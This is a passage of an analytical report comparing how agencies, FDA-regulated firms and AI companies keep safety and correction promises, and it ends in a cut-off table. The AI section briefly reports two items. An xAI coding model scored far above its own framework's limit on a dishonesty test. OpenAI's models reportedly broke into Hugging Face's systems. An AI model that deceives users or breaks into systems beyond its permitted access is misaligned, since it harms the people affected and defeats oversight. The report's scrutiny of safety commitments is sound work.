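HHS-OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) examined a random sample of 100 deficiencies in each of nine states and found that seven states did not always verify corrections as required. In those seven, the state agencies lacked sufficient evidence for 326 of 700 deficiencies, or 47 per cent.

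That percentage leaves out the two states that did better. If those two had no failures, the share across all nine would be 36 per cent. Results also varied widely between states. Kansas failed to follow up on 52 per cent of deficiencies and North Carolina on an estimated 5 per cent, McKnight's reported. North Carolina disputed some of the cases behind its figure, according to Carolina Public Press.

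The audits measured whether the state could show that a nursing home had kept its promise, and often the state couldn't. Some homes may have made the correction without the state asking for proof, and some states may have checked without keeping a record, so the share of problems left unfixed may be lower than 47 per cent.

The cause was often a deliberate practice. HHS-OIG found that, for less serious deficiencies, six of the seven states treated the correction plan itself as confirmation that the home was complying with the rules.

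Many fixes may not have lasted. HHS-OIG also looked at deficiencies from 2013 to 2017 and found that some nursing homes had the same ones repeatedly. It suggested that homes may not have made the changes needed to stop problems recurring, according to Skilled Nursing News' *OIG* (2019).

### Comparing the results

The table includes one more audit, of the Federal Highway Administration. The Transportation Department gives its staff 30 days to fix critical and high-risk weaknesses. The administration missed that limit for 80 per cent of 541 critical weaknesses and 91 per cent of 1,366 high-risk ones, FreightWaves reported. The 30 days is a general rule, though, and nobody had judged whether each fix could be ready in that time.

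| Domain | Source and year | Late or unverified | Denominator | Share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA computer systems | GAO, 2025 | Weaknesses open after the due date | 270 | at least 7% | Cohort, including work done before VA set the dates |
| IRS security plans | TIGTA, 2023 | Plans open after the original date | 3,592 | at least 13% | Near-cohort of mixed ages |
| VA security programme | GAO, 2025 | Areas with a later date after nine months | 10 | 40% | Cohort, but very small |
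| IRS open plans | TIGTA, 2023 | Plans open after the original date | 1,231 | 37% | Backlog |
| Education Department internal audits | U.S. Department of Education, 2024 | Audits open over a year after the decision | 17 | 53% | Backlog |
| VA security recommendations | VA OIG, 2026 | Recommendations carried over | 23 | 74% | Backlog without due dates |
| Energy Department security recommendations | MeriTalk, fiscal 2024 | Recommendations still open | 63 | 70% | Backlog without due dates |
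| IRS closed actions | TIGTA, 2024 | Wrongly closed or ineffective | 20 | 10% | Sample chosen for higher risk |
| Nursing homes | HHS-OIG, 2019 | Corrections without sufficient evidence | 700 | 47% | Random samples, but only from states with failures |
| Highway administration | FreightWaves, 2024 | Critical and high-risk weaknesses over 30 days | 1,907 | about 88% | General time limit, no individual promises |

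Only the two VA rows marked "cohort" follow a fixed set of promises from the start, and one of those has just ten items. The IRS row of 3,592 comes close, but it mixes plans that were four years old with plans only a few months old. The low percentages at the top of the table are the most likely to be too low, because they leave out fixes that were completed late. The rows measure different things, so averaging them wouldn't show how often agencies miss their dates.

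### Why plans run late

Agencies most often blame delays on a lack of money and staff. The IRS team that oversees security plans shrank from 16 people in 2016 to eight in 2022, partly because some of its work moved elsewhere. Each of the eight had about 225 plans to manage. In the IRS's research and statistics unit, 140 of 160 active plans were late (88 per cent), and the equivalent of one and a half employees worked on the technical problems. After auditors first interviewed the unit, it submitted evidence to close 25 plans. Some of the delay may have been in the paperwork, or the unit may have worked faster because auditors were watching.

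Better management seems to help. TIGTA found that the units with the most late plans had no procedures of their own for managing plans. Managers of one large IRS computer system had hired two employees and written new procedures, and 30 per cent of their plans were late. But the criminal investigation unit, which had trouble hiring and keeping technical staff, had also introduced a new process, and 57 per cent of its plans were late. That process was less than a year old, so the unit may not have had time to work through its older plans.

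Each IRS system had an official responsible for its corrective action plans, but these officials didn't always have enough power to carry them out. In 2020 the chief information officer ruled that units outside the technology department shouldn't employ their own staff for cybersecurity and other technology work. Managers in several units told TIGTA that they couldn't hire the technical people they needed to fix the weaknesses. Until March 2023, the team overseeing the plans also had no formal way to take a problem to more senior managers when a unit didn't follow the rules.

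Some fixes depend on people outside the agency. In 2018 auditors criticised how the Education Department handled complaints about student privacy. The department decided it needed to change its regulations, and expects to send the final rule to the White House budget office in March 2027. Another of its fixes has to wait until Congress renews the main federal law on schools. The department gave December 2028 as the completion date, but it can't make Congress act by then. VA officials blamed delays on staff cuts, unfinished modernisation projects and decisions that others had yet to make.

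Auditors rarely test whether a date was realistic. One of the IRS's wrongly closed items suggests that uniform time limits can be a problem. The policy allowed 60 days for the high-risk weaknesses, but no vendor supplied a fix, so the IRS needed extra time to write and test its own. It eventually set a date of October 2025, almost five years after it first closed the item.

By July 2025, VA had fixed 93 per cent of its high-risk weaknesses, 87 per cent of the moderate ones and 84 per cent of the low-risk ones, which suggests it wasn't doing the low-risk fixes first to improve its numbers. The highway administration also did slightly better on critical weaknesses than on high-risk ones, though it did badly on both. But priorities aren't always clear. DHS OIG told the Department of Homeland Security to resolve conflicting guidance on which weaknesses to fix first.

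There is better evidence that agencies do the cheap fixes first. The IRS had finished with 72 per cent of its plans from 2018 to 2022, but those plans made up only about 15 per cent of the expected cost of all the fixes from that period ($134.5 million of $905 million). The estimates are rough, because the IRS hadn't replaced them with actual costs for any of the 3,139 plans. Still, the gap is so large that the 72 per cent figure probably greatly understates how much work was left.

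Agencies don't always put interim safeguards in place while a fix is delayed. Agriculture Department officials blamed their late fixes on a lack of resources, but the department's inspector general pointed out that they hadn't arranged any alternative measures in the meantime. VA's inspector general recommended a better process for putting interim safeguards in place when a fix would miss its deadline, but VA hadn't carried this out as of July 2025.

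## FDA records on corrective action and promised safety studies

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it often requires the maker to run further studies by set dates. Of the required studies still open in September 2024, 30 per cent were behind schedule. FDA's records on these studies are the best evidence it publishes on how often safety promises slip. It also publishes many figures on how makers of medical devices correct problems, but these mainly show how often inspectors found a weak process, not how often makers missed a promise.

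### How device makers correct problems

Device makers handle safety problems through corrective and preventive action (CAPA). A training presentation by Tartal, an FDA official, explains that the process is meant to find problems, deal with their causes and confirm that the remedy worked.

Suppose that users of an insulin pump complain about leaking cartridges. The manufacturer would go through six steps:

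1. Collect data. Staff put the complaints together with other records, such as test failures and returned pumps, and look for a pattern.
2. Investigate the cause. The leak might come from a badly designed seal, a supplier's new material or unclear instructions.
3. Choose an action. Replacing the leaking cartridges corrects the immediate problem, while redesigning the seal should stop it recurring.
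4. Verify the action. Engineers test the new seal before the company relies on it.
5. Put it in place. The company changes its production process and tells the staff responsible for quality.
6. Check that it worked. Staff watch whether complaints about leaks fall and stay down, and senior managers review the results.

FDA training slides on the old device rule combine the test before launch and the check afterwards into one requirement to verify or validate that the action is effective. It helps to keep the two separate, because a seal can pass every laboratory test and still leak in use.

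Companies can also do the check badly. In January 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to the insulin pump maker Beta Bionics. *FDA Medical Device Warning Letter Trends 2024–2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had used its own employees, instead of the people who use the device, to test whether a correction worked. It had also calculated complaint rates by dividing by an inflated count of the occasions when something could go wrong, which made the rates look lower.

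### What changed in February 2026

A new FDA regulation for medical devices took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, an international quality management standard that regulators in many other countries already use. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a page of answers to common questions, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar", so manufacturers still have to correct problems and check the results.

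The new rule uses different vocabulary, taking its definitions of "correction", "corrective action" and "preventive action" from the standard, according to *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. It also applies risk management to a device's whole life, whereas the old rule applied it only to the device's design.

The biggest change for anyone who oversees safety promises is that FDA inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and its management reviews, which the old rule kept from them. This includes records from before February 2026. Inspectors can therefore find out whether managers knew that a fix had failed. Staff may write less candid audits as a result, although FDA points out that manufacturers already have to show these documents to other regulators.

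### Form 483 and the warning letter

If an FDA inspector sees anything that may break the law, the inspector lists it on a Form 483 and gives the form to the company's managers at the end of the inspection. The form isn't FDA's final decision, and it doesn't cover every problem at the site. FDA encourages companies to reply in writing with a corrective action plan and then carry it out quickly.

The reply is voluntary, but FDA's 2026 draft guidance recommends sending one within 15 business days, according to *FDA drafts guidance on best practices* by the regulatory affairs society RAPS. FDA may ignore a late reply when it decides how serious the inspection results are, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

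FDA then classifies the inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated or official action indicated. In the most serious cases it may send a warning letter. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes the letter as a chance for the company to correct the problem voluntarily and promptly before FDA starts enforcement. The company usually has 15 working days to answer this letter too.

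FDA often misses its own timetable for warning letters. Its manual gives staff 15 working days after an inspection to recommend a letter and another 15 to approve or reject it. *Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) found that letters arrive an average of 124 days after the inspection. A company that has heard nothing for two months may still receive one.

### The close-out letter

FDA can end the warning letter process with a close-out letter, but only after the company has made the corrections and FDA has verified them, by visiting again or by other means. A company's statement that it has acted or will act is not enough. This rule is stricter than most closure rules at other agencies.

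FDA applied this rule to Gojo, a hand sanitiser maker, after a January 2020 warning letter about the company's product claims. In FDA's *Gojo Industries Inc* (2020), the agency refused to issue a close-out letter because it couldn't verify all of the corrections, though it didn't accuse Gojo of failing to make them.

FDA verifies corrective work before it closes a case but leaves part of the effectiveness check until afterwards. It warned the device maker Clinicon in June 2019 and closed the case 22 months later. The close-out letter, *Clinicon Corp* (2021), states that the company "appears" to have addressed the violations and that later inspections will assess whether the corrections are adequate and sustainable.

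### How often inspectors cite CAPA problems

In fiscal 2025, FDA inspectors cited device makers 2,660 times, and 279 of those citations (10.5 per cent) were for missing or inadequate corrective and preventive action (CAPA) procedures, more than for any other requirement. Another 63 were for poor CAPA records. These counts come from *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, an analysis of FDA's spreadsheet by the trade site GMP Insiders.

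The 10.5 per cent is a share of citations, and one inspection can produce several. A rate per inspection is more useful, but FDA doesn't make it easy to calculate. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025 gives a total of 3,732 inspections, with drug and device makers combined. It doesn't give a separate number for devices, so only a rough calculation is possible:

279 ÷ 3,732 = 7 per cent

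This assumes at most one such citation per inspection. The true rate for device inspections is probably higher, because the total includes inspections of drug makers. FDA's *Inspection Observations* says the citation spreadsheets leave out forms that inspectors prepared by hand, and the agency's online database, *Inspections*, leaves out inspections awaiting a final enforcement decision.

Even an exact rate wouldn't measure how often companies fail to deliver a promised fix. An inspector can cite a company for vague CAPA procedures even if it has corrected every problem on time, and a company with excellent procedures can still finish its corrections a year late.

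FDA also doesn't choose which companies to inspect at random. It selects sites partly by how dangerous the product is, past recalls and earlier inspection results, and 355 of the 3,732 inspections followed a complaint or another sign of trouble. These inspections reached at most about one in eight of the 29,178 device establishments registered in fiscal 2025. The rest may well have fewer CAPA problems than the ones FDA visited, but we can't tell from these figures.

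Companies that receive warning letters are a still more selective group. FDA sent device makers 44 of these letters in fiscal 2025, and 26 (59 per cent) cited CAPA, according to ECA's *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices* (2025). CAPA problems are therefore common among companies in serious trouble, but the 59 per cent doesn't apply to device makers as a whole, an industry with more than 29,000 registered establishments.

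ECA also found that the number of device letters about the quality rules rose from 27 to 38 in a year. Companies may have become worse at following the rules. But *FDA inspections in 2025*, a review by the law firm Reed Smith, found that FDA also carried out more device inspections that year. More inspections would tend to produce more letters.

The new regulation will make later comparisons harder. According to an FDA official, the top observations in the first inspections under the regulation included risk management, purchasing and complaint handling (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). If CAPA citations fall in fiscal 2026, one reason could be that inspectors now record the same weaknesses under other headings.

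The early results also probably understate how serious the inspection findings were. Chen reports that FDA had posted results for 93 device inspections from the first weeks of the new rule, and none was classed as "official action", compared with 3.7 per cent before. The database omits cases still waiting for an enforcement decision, so the worst inspections would be among the last to appear.

### Closer evidence of failed fixes

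Repeat findings would be better evidence than a single year's citations. If an inspector cites a company for inadequate complaint handling in 2023 and again in 2025, its first fix was probably missing, incomplete or short-lived. FDA's yearly spreadsheets can't show this because they give only the number of times inspectors cited each regulation. The online database links citations to individual inspections, so a researcher could use it to follow companies from one visit to the next. This would still miss the handwritten forms, and two citations under one regulation can concern different problems.

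Individual warning letters sometimes contain information that the totals lack. In September 2025, FDA sent letters covering three Philips sites that make ultrasound equipment and heart-imaging software. According to Chen, the company had missed its own target dates for 54 complaint investigations, 23 of them by more than 100 days. Thirty-two of the 54 were associated with official reports of device problems. Chen does not give the total number of investigations, so it is unclear whether 54 was a large share.

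FDA seems to be paying more attention to whether companies follow through. In many of the device warning letters it sent in 2025, the agency explicitly committed to a follow-up inspection, according to *FDA medical device inspections in 2025*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Medline's failed effectiveness check

A March 2026 FDA warning letter to Medline, a medical supplies company, shows how a well-designed process can fail at the last step. FDA had inspected a Medline factory in Glens Falls, New York, that makes kits for heart and blood vessel procedures. This account follows Chen's summary of the letter.

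Medline had opened a CAPA to deal with a product problem and set itself a threshold for judging the result, 15.98 complaints per million. If the fix didn't work, its written procedure required staff to send the CAPA back to an earlier stage.

The complaint rate was above the threshold in each of the first three quarters of 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Complaints per million | Above the threshold by |
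|---|---|---|
| First | 16.90 | 6% |
| Second | 16.44 | 3% |
| Third | 26.81 | 68% |

Medline didn't send the CAPA back after any of these results, although its procedure made no exception for near misses. The first two were close enough to the threshold that someone might have attributed them to chance, and the rate fell slightly in the second quarter. When the inspectors arrived in December, the first failed result was at least eight months old.

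FDA objected that Medline had broken its own procedure. The company had already decided what complaint rate would count as failure, so FDA didn't need to argue about whether 16.90 complaints per million was dangerous. In the same letter, FDA also criticised how Medline verified its designs, cleaned the factory and tested for safety.

After discussions with FDA, Medline began removing a type of heart-imaging syringe from the market. The letter described so many problems that the failed check may not have been the only reason. Acting in the spring might not have prevented the third-quarter jump, but Medline would have had two more quarters to look for the cause.

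Medline collected the right data and compared it with a threshold, but no one had to act on the result. A review that asked only whether Medline had an effectiveness check would have passed the company. An AI company that tests whether a safeguard still works could fail in the same way.

### How long close-out takes

Few FDA warning letters get a close-out letter. Li and Gibbs looked at 3,678 warning letters sent since January 2020 and found close-out letters for 431 (11.7 per cent). In 2011, about two years after FDA introduced close-out letters, the share was 17.8 per cent.

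Some of the 88 per cent of companies whose letters were still open may have fixed their problems before FDA, short of staff, came back to check. Others had received their letters only weeks earlier. Li and Gibbs expect that most companies with an open warning letter will never get it closed, and they blame both the companies and FDA's limited resources. The figures are also weak evidence about devices, because FDA's tobacco centre sent 1,237 of the letters and its device centre sent 245.

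FDA closed 431 of the letters, in an average of 486 days. A separate FDA report on inspections gives a much longer time, a median of 1,722 days (4.7 years) from warning letter to close-out.

The two figures cover different cases. The 1,722-day figure covers drug factories with manufacturing problems whose cases FDA resolved in fiscal 2024, however old the warning letter was. It rests on few cases, since FDA resolved only 23 actions in that group, including import bans and formal meetings as well as warning letters. Li and Gibbs included many simpler cases, such as letters about tobacco sales. They also started with letters from 2020, so a case that takes seven years couldn't have appeared in their average yet.

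Both periods include the time FDA took to return and inspect, so they are longer than the time companies took to fix their problems. But they leave out every company that never finished, and FDA acknowledges that some manufacturers choose not to fix their problems or never fix them adequately.

FDA has more leverage over a company that wants approval for a new product. In fiscal 2024, 58 drug facilities did not adequately correct problems listed on a Form 483, and FDA staff recommended withholding approval of applications that depended on those facilities. The report omits the number of facilities that did correct their problems, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

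### Studies promised after a drug's approval

Post-approval studies are much more like safety promises with deadlines. FDA approves a drug once the evidence is good enough, even if some questions remain, such as whether it causes a rare side effect or is safe for children. The maker then has to study those questions while patients are taking the drug.

Some of these studies are a legal requirement, and others are commitments that the company agrees to in writing without being obliged to. Each is supposed to have a schedule with dates for the study plan, the end of the study and the final report. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* sorts them into seven categories:

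- Pending: the study hasn't started, and its planned start date hasn't passed.
- Ongoing: the study is on or ahead of its original schedule.
- Delayed: the study is behind its original schedule.
- Terminated: the company stopped the study early and hasn't sent a final report.
- Submitted: FDA has the final report.
- Fulfilled: FDA has confirmed in writing that the company met its obligation.
- Released: FDA has told the company that it no longer has to do the study, because it is no longer feasible or useful or because the company has withdrawn the drug application.

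The first five categories count as open and the last two as closed. "Off schedule" means delayed or terminated, and nearly all off-schedule studies are delayed.

Under these definitions, a study still counts as delayed if the company has trouble recruiting patients and FDA accepts that it needs more time. Whether the company had a good excuse is a separate question that matters for enforcement. This separation is valuable because an overseer can be flexible about a deadline and still keep a record that the company missed it.

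Studies in children are an exception. If FDA extends the deadline for one, the new date becomes the "original" date and the study is on schedule again.

### How many studies are late

The latest report shows the status of the studies as of 30 September 2024. FDA announced the report about eighteen months later, in April 2026, although FDA updates a public database of some of the same studies every quarter.

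| Type of study | Open | Off schedule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, serious safety risks | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Required, use in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Required, accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Required, approval based on animal tests | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All required studies | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |
| Agreed commitments | 386 | 79 | 20% |

Children's studies are off schedule more often than any other type, even though they are the only ones that FDA can stop counting as late by granting an extension. Most studies for drugs approved on animal tests have no deadline, because companies can run them only in an emergency, such as an outbreak or attack.

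All of these percentages describe a backlog. FDA warns against comparing them from year to year because studies keep entering and leaving the backlog.

They also miss some late work. A study that finishes two years late moves from "delayed" to "submitted", which counts as on schedule, and then to "fulfilled". The IRS's security records have the same weakness, since completing a late plan removes it from the late count. The FDA's records can also overstate lateness, because a study is marked delayed as soon as it misses any date in its schedule. A company that starts six months late could still deliver the final report on time.

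Companies also have to send FDA a yearly progress report. Of the 750 due in fiscal 2024, 78 per cent arrived on time, 9 per cent were late and 13 per cent didn't arrive during the year. When a report is missing, FDA relies on the most recent information it has, so a study can still be listed as on track after it has run into problems.

### What happened to the studies promised in 2018

FDA also groups the studies by the year it set them, which allows an approximate cohort rate. The studies set in fiscal 2018 were six to seven years old in September 2024.

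| Status in September 2024 | Required studies | Agreed commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Released | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Ongoing, on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Pending, on schedule | 13 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

After at least six years, FDA had confirmed only about a third of the required studies as complete. Of the rest, 46 were still on schedule and 19 were waiting for FDA's verdict, so they had not all slipped. Excluding the 46 on schedule, 75 of 270 studies, or 28 per cent, were delayed. At least that share missed a date at some point, and some of the fulfilled, submitted and released studies probably ran late too.

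The 64 released studies are hard to classify. If a company has taken its drug off the market, there may be nothing left to study, and it would be unfair to call that a broken promise. Other releases look more like slips. In fiscal 2024, FDA released companies from 81 required studies, and in 19 of those cases it recorded the requirement as "not met" and issued a revised one. If the revised requirement has a new schedule, the count of open studies no longer shows the original delay.

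Companies completed a much larger share of the studies they had agreed to than of the ones the law required. Among studies from fiscal 2019, they also fulfilled more of the agreed commitments (71 per cent) than of the required studies (40 per cent). The required group includes children's studies, which often can't start until safety data from adults are available, and companies may be more willing to volunteer for studies that are quick and cheap, so the gap doesn't prove that voluntary promises work better.

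### Studies already open in 2007

A longer record began in September 2007, when Congress told FDA to conduct an annual review of all the studies open at that time. FDA's drug centre had 1,553 of them. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows the same studies to the end of 2024.

FDA reports that 98 per cent of the studies are now closed, but that includes 406 (26 per cent) that it released companies from. Companies fulfilled 1,119 (72 per cent). Another 28 were still open after more than seventeen years, including 14 that were delayed.

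These percentages don't give the odds for a newly promised study, because the group started as a backlog. The record also can't show how many of the 1,119 studies were finished on time. Its strength is that FDA has followed the whole group, including studies it later cancelled, so closed studies stay in the total.

The first review also found that for 565 studies, more than a third of the total, the company had already sent its final report but FDA hadn't yet closed the study. By the eighth review, FDA had cut that number to 15. When an overseer is slow to read what companies send, the companies can look less reliable than they are.

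FDA's records were poor at the start. Reviewers couldn't establish the status of 39 studies because the documents were inadequate, and 30 others weren't in the database. The last of these cases weren't resolved until the third review. Years later, FDA discovered that it had listed 12 studies as fulfilled when it had released the companies from doing them.

### Late trials under accelerated approval

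Delay matters most when nobody has yet confirmed that a drug helps patients. Under accelerated approval, FDA lets a company sell a drug based on a predicted benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real. If the trial is late, patients may spend extra years exposed to the side effects of a drug that doesn't work.

In September 2024, 19 of the 113 open studies under accelerated approval (17 per cent) were delayed, compared with 30 per cent of required studies as a whole. The other 94 accelerated-approval studies were on schedule, although 32 of those hadn't started.

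Closer monitoring may be part of the reason. Companies have to report on these trials about every six months, twice as often as for other studies. They also have a strong commercial incentive to prove the drug works. FDA's figures don't show how much each factor matters, how late the 19 trials were, or how many patients were taking the drugs in the meantime.

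## AI companies' record on safety promises

Nobody audits AI companies' safety promises the way GAO audits federal agencies, so the evidence comes from several smaller sources. Two of them cover promises with fixed dates. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and at least seven missed the deadline. Anthropic has published dated safety goals since February 2026, and it missed the original date for at least two of the seven that have come due. Most other promises have no date, so the evidence covers whether companies can show that they kept a promise, how they interpret it and whether they later weaken it.

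### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publicly report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024.

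The commitments don't specify what a company must do to fulfil them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on protecting models from theft, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

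OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with four (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average was about 52 per cent, but the figures Wang and colleagues published differ slightly: 52 per cent in the abstract on the journal's website, 54 in the abstract inside the published paper, 53 in the preprint and 53.3 in the results section. The company scores they list add up to 252 out of 480, or 52.5 per cent, so 54 is probably an error.

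The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average of 22.9 per cent given in the results section can't be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21 per cent.

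### Why an undisclosed action counts as a failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if they found a document in which the company itself showed that it had met the indicator. They didn't use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company with excellent security that it never described would therefore score zero, just like a company with no security.

This seems harsh, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The researchers acknowledge both points but argue that companies that made such prominent public promises and say they support transparency should be willing to show what they did. They also note that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

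The 52 per cent is therefore the share of promised actions that companies had publicly documented. The share they actually carried out could be higher, just as some nursing homes may have made corrections that state inspectors couldn't confirm.

Some of the scoring was generous, though. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. It's unclear whether the harsh or the generous scoring affected the average more.

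The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The members may have better safety practices, but they are also among the largest AI developers and can afford more staff to document their work. Some commitments were also a poor fit for the other companies. For example, a firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect.

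Since the commitments had no due dates, the study can't show how often companies were late.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to judge because every company had the same deadline. The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 each agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. METR (2025) listed the frameworks that existed in March and updated the list in December.

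| Result | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Final framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 9 |
| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| No framework for severe risks by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

So at least seven of the 16 (44 per cent) missed the deadline. A few of the nine in the first row may also have been slightly late, since METR's March list doesn't give exact publication dates. By December, ten months after the deadline, only one more company, xAI, had delivered, raising the share from 56 to 63 per cent.

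Two of the six had published related documents. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR doesn't count either among the companies with frameworks.

xAI's draft came out on the day of the deadline. However, xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it didn't cover any version of Grok that people could use at the time. The final version was more complete, but in it xAI (2025) describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is a weaker promise than saying it will use them.

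The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test, asking whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. It concluded that ten of the 16 had not, including Meta, which did have a framework. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Unlike the count of missing frameworks, these grades depend on Midas's judgement of what a good framework contains.

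A framework published on time can still contain weak promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere, one of the nine companies in the table's first row, scored lowest, with 8 per cent.

### Three disputed releases

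The Midas Project has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models in breach of their own frameworks. The details of these cases, including the companies' answers, come from the Midas Project's own article in Model Republic.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. Midas argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

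OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company may never have to use a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure reliably.

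Google's case depends more on facts than on wording. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", as this one seems to have done.

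A Google spokesperson told Midas that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When Midas asked again, Google added that further safety tests had cleared the new version for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with separate safety documentation. Midas suspects, plausibly but without proof, that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. Google may have done every evaluation it promised, but outsiders can't check without seeing the results and their dates.

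xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Midas objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts for itself, as coding models often do.

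This is the strongest of the three accusations, because the limit was precise and the model exceeded it by more than 20 points. The only dispute is over which models the limit covers. If xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

In all three cases the company decided what its own rule meant, and no independent body could settle the question before the model was released.

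### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Midas's September 2026 complaint is more serious because it concerns a promise that OpenAI has a legal duty to keep. SB 53, a California law, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework it published for this purpose in May 2026, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, the model gets a risk tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards.

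OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' safety documents didn't mention the tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it was complying with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The company calls that framework the foundation of its approach. When it published the newer document, it similarly presented it as a way to explain how its practices align with legal requirements (OpenAI).

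This explains why OpenAI has two frameworks but not why the tiers are missing. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so the older assessments can't replace the missing tiers. The omission was badly timed, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. California has since sued the company (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

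OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it is unclear whether it had to publish them. If it never assigned them, it broke a promise it had written a few months earlier.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Companies sometimes change a promise before anyone can test whether they will keep it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

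Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul promise as Zhipu AI, still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline.

These grades are a poor measure of how well companies keep promises, because they also reflect many other things, such as test scores, privacy and military work, and each expert chose how much weight to give each one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.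 The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. The table is based on GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
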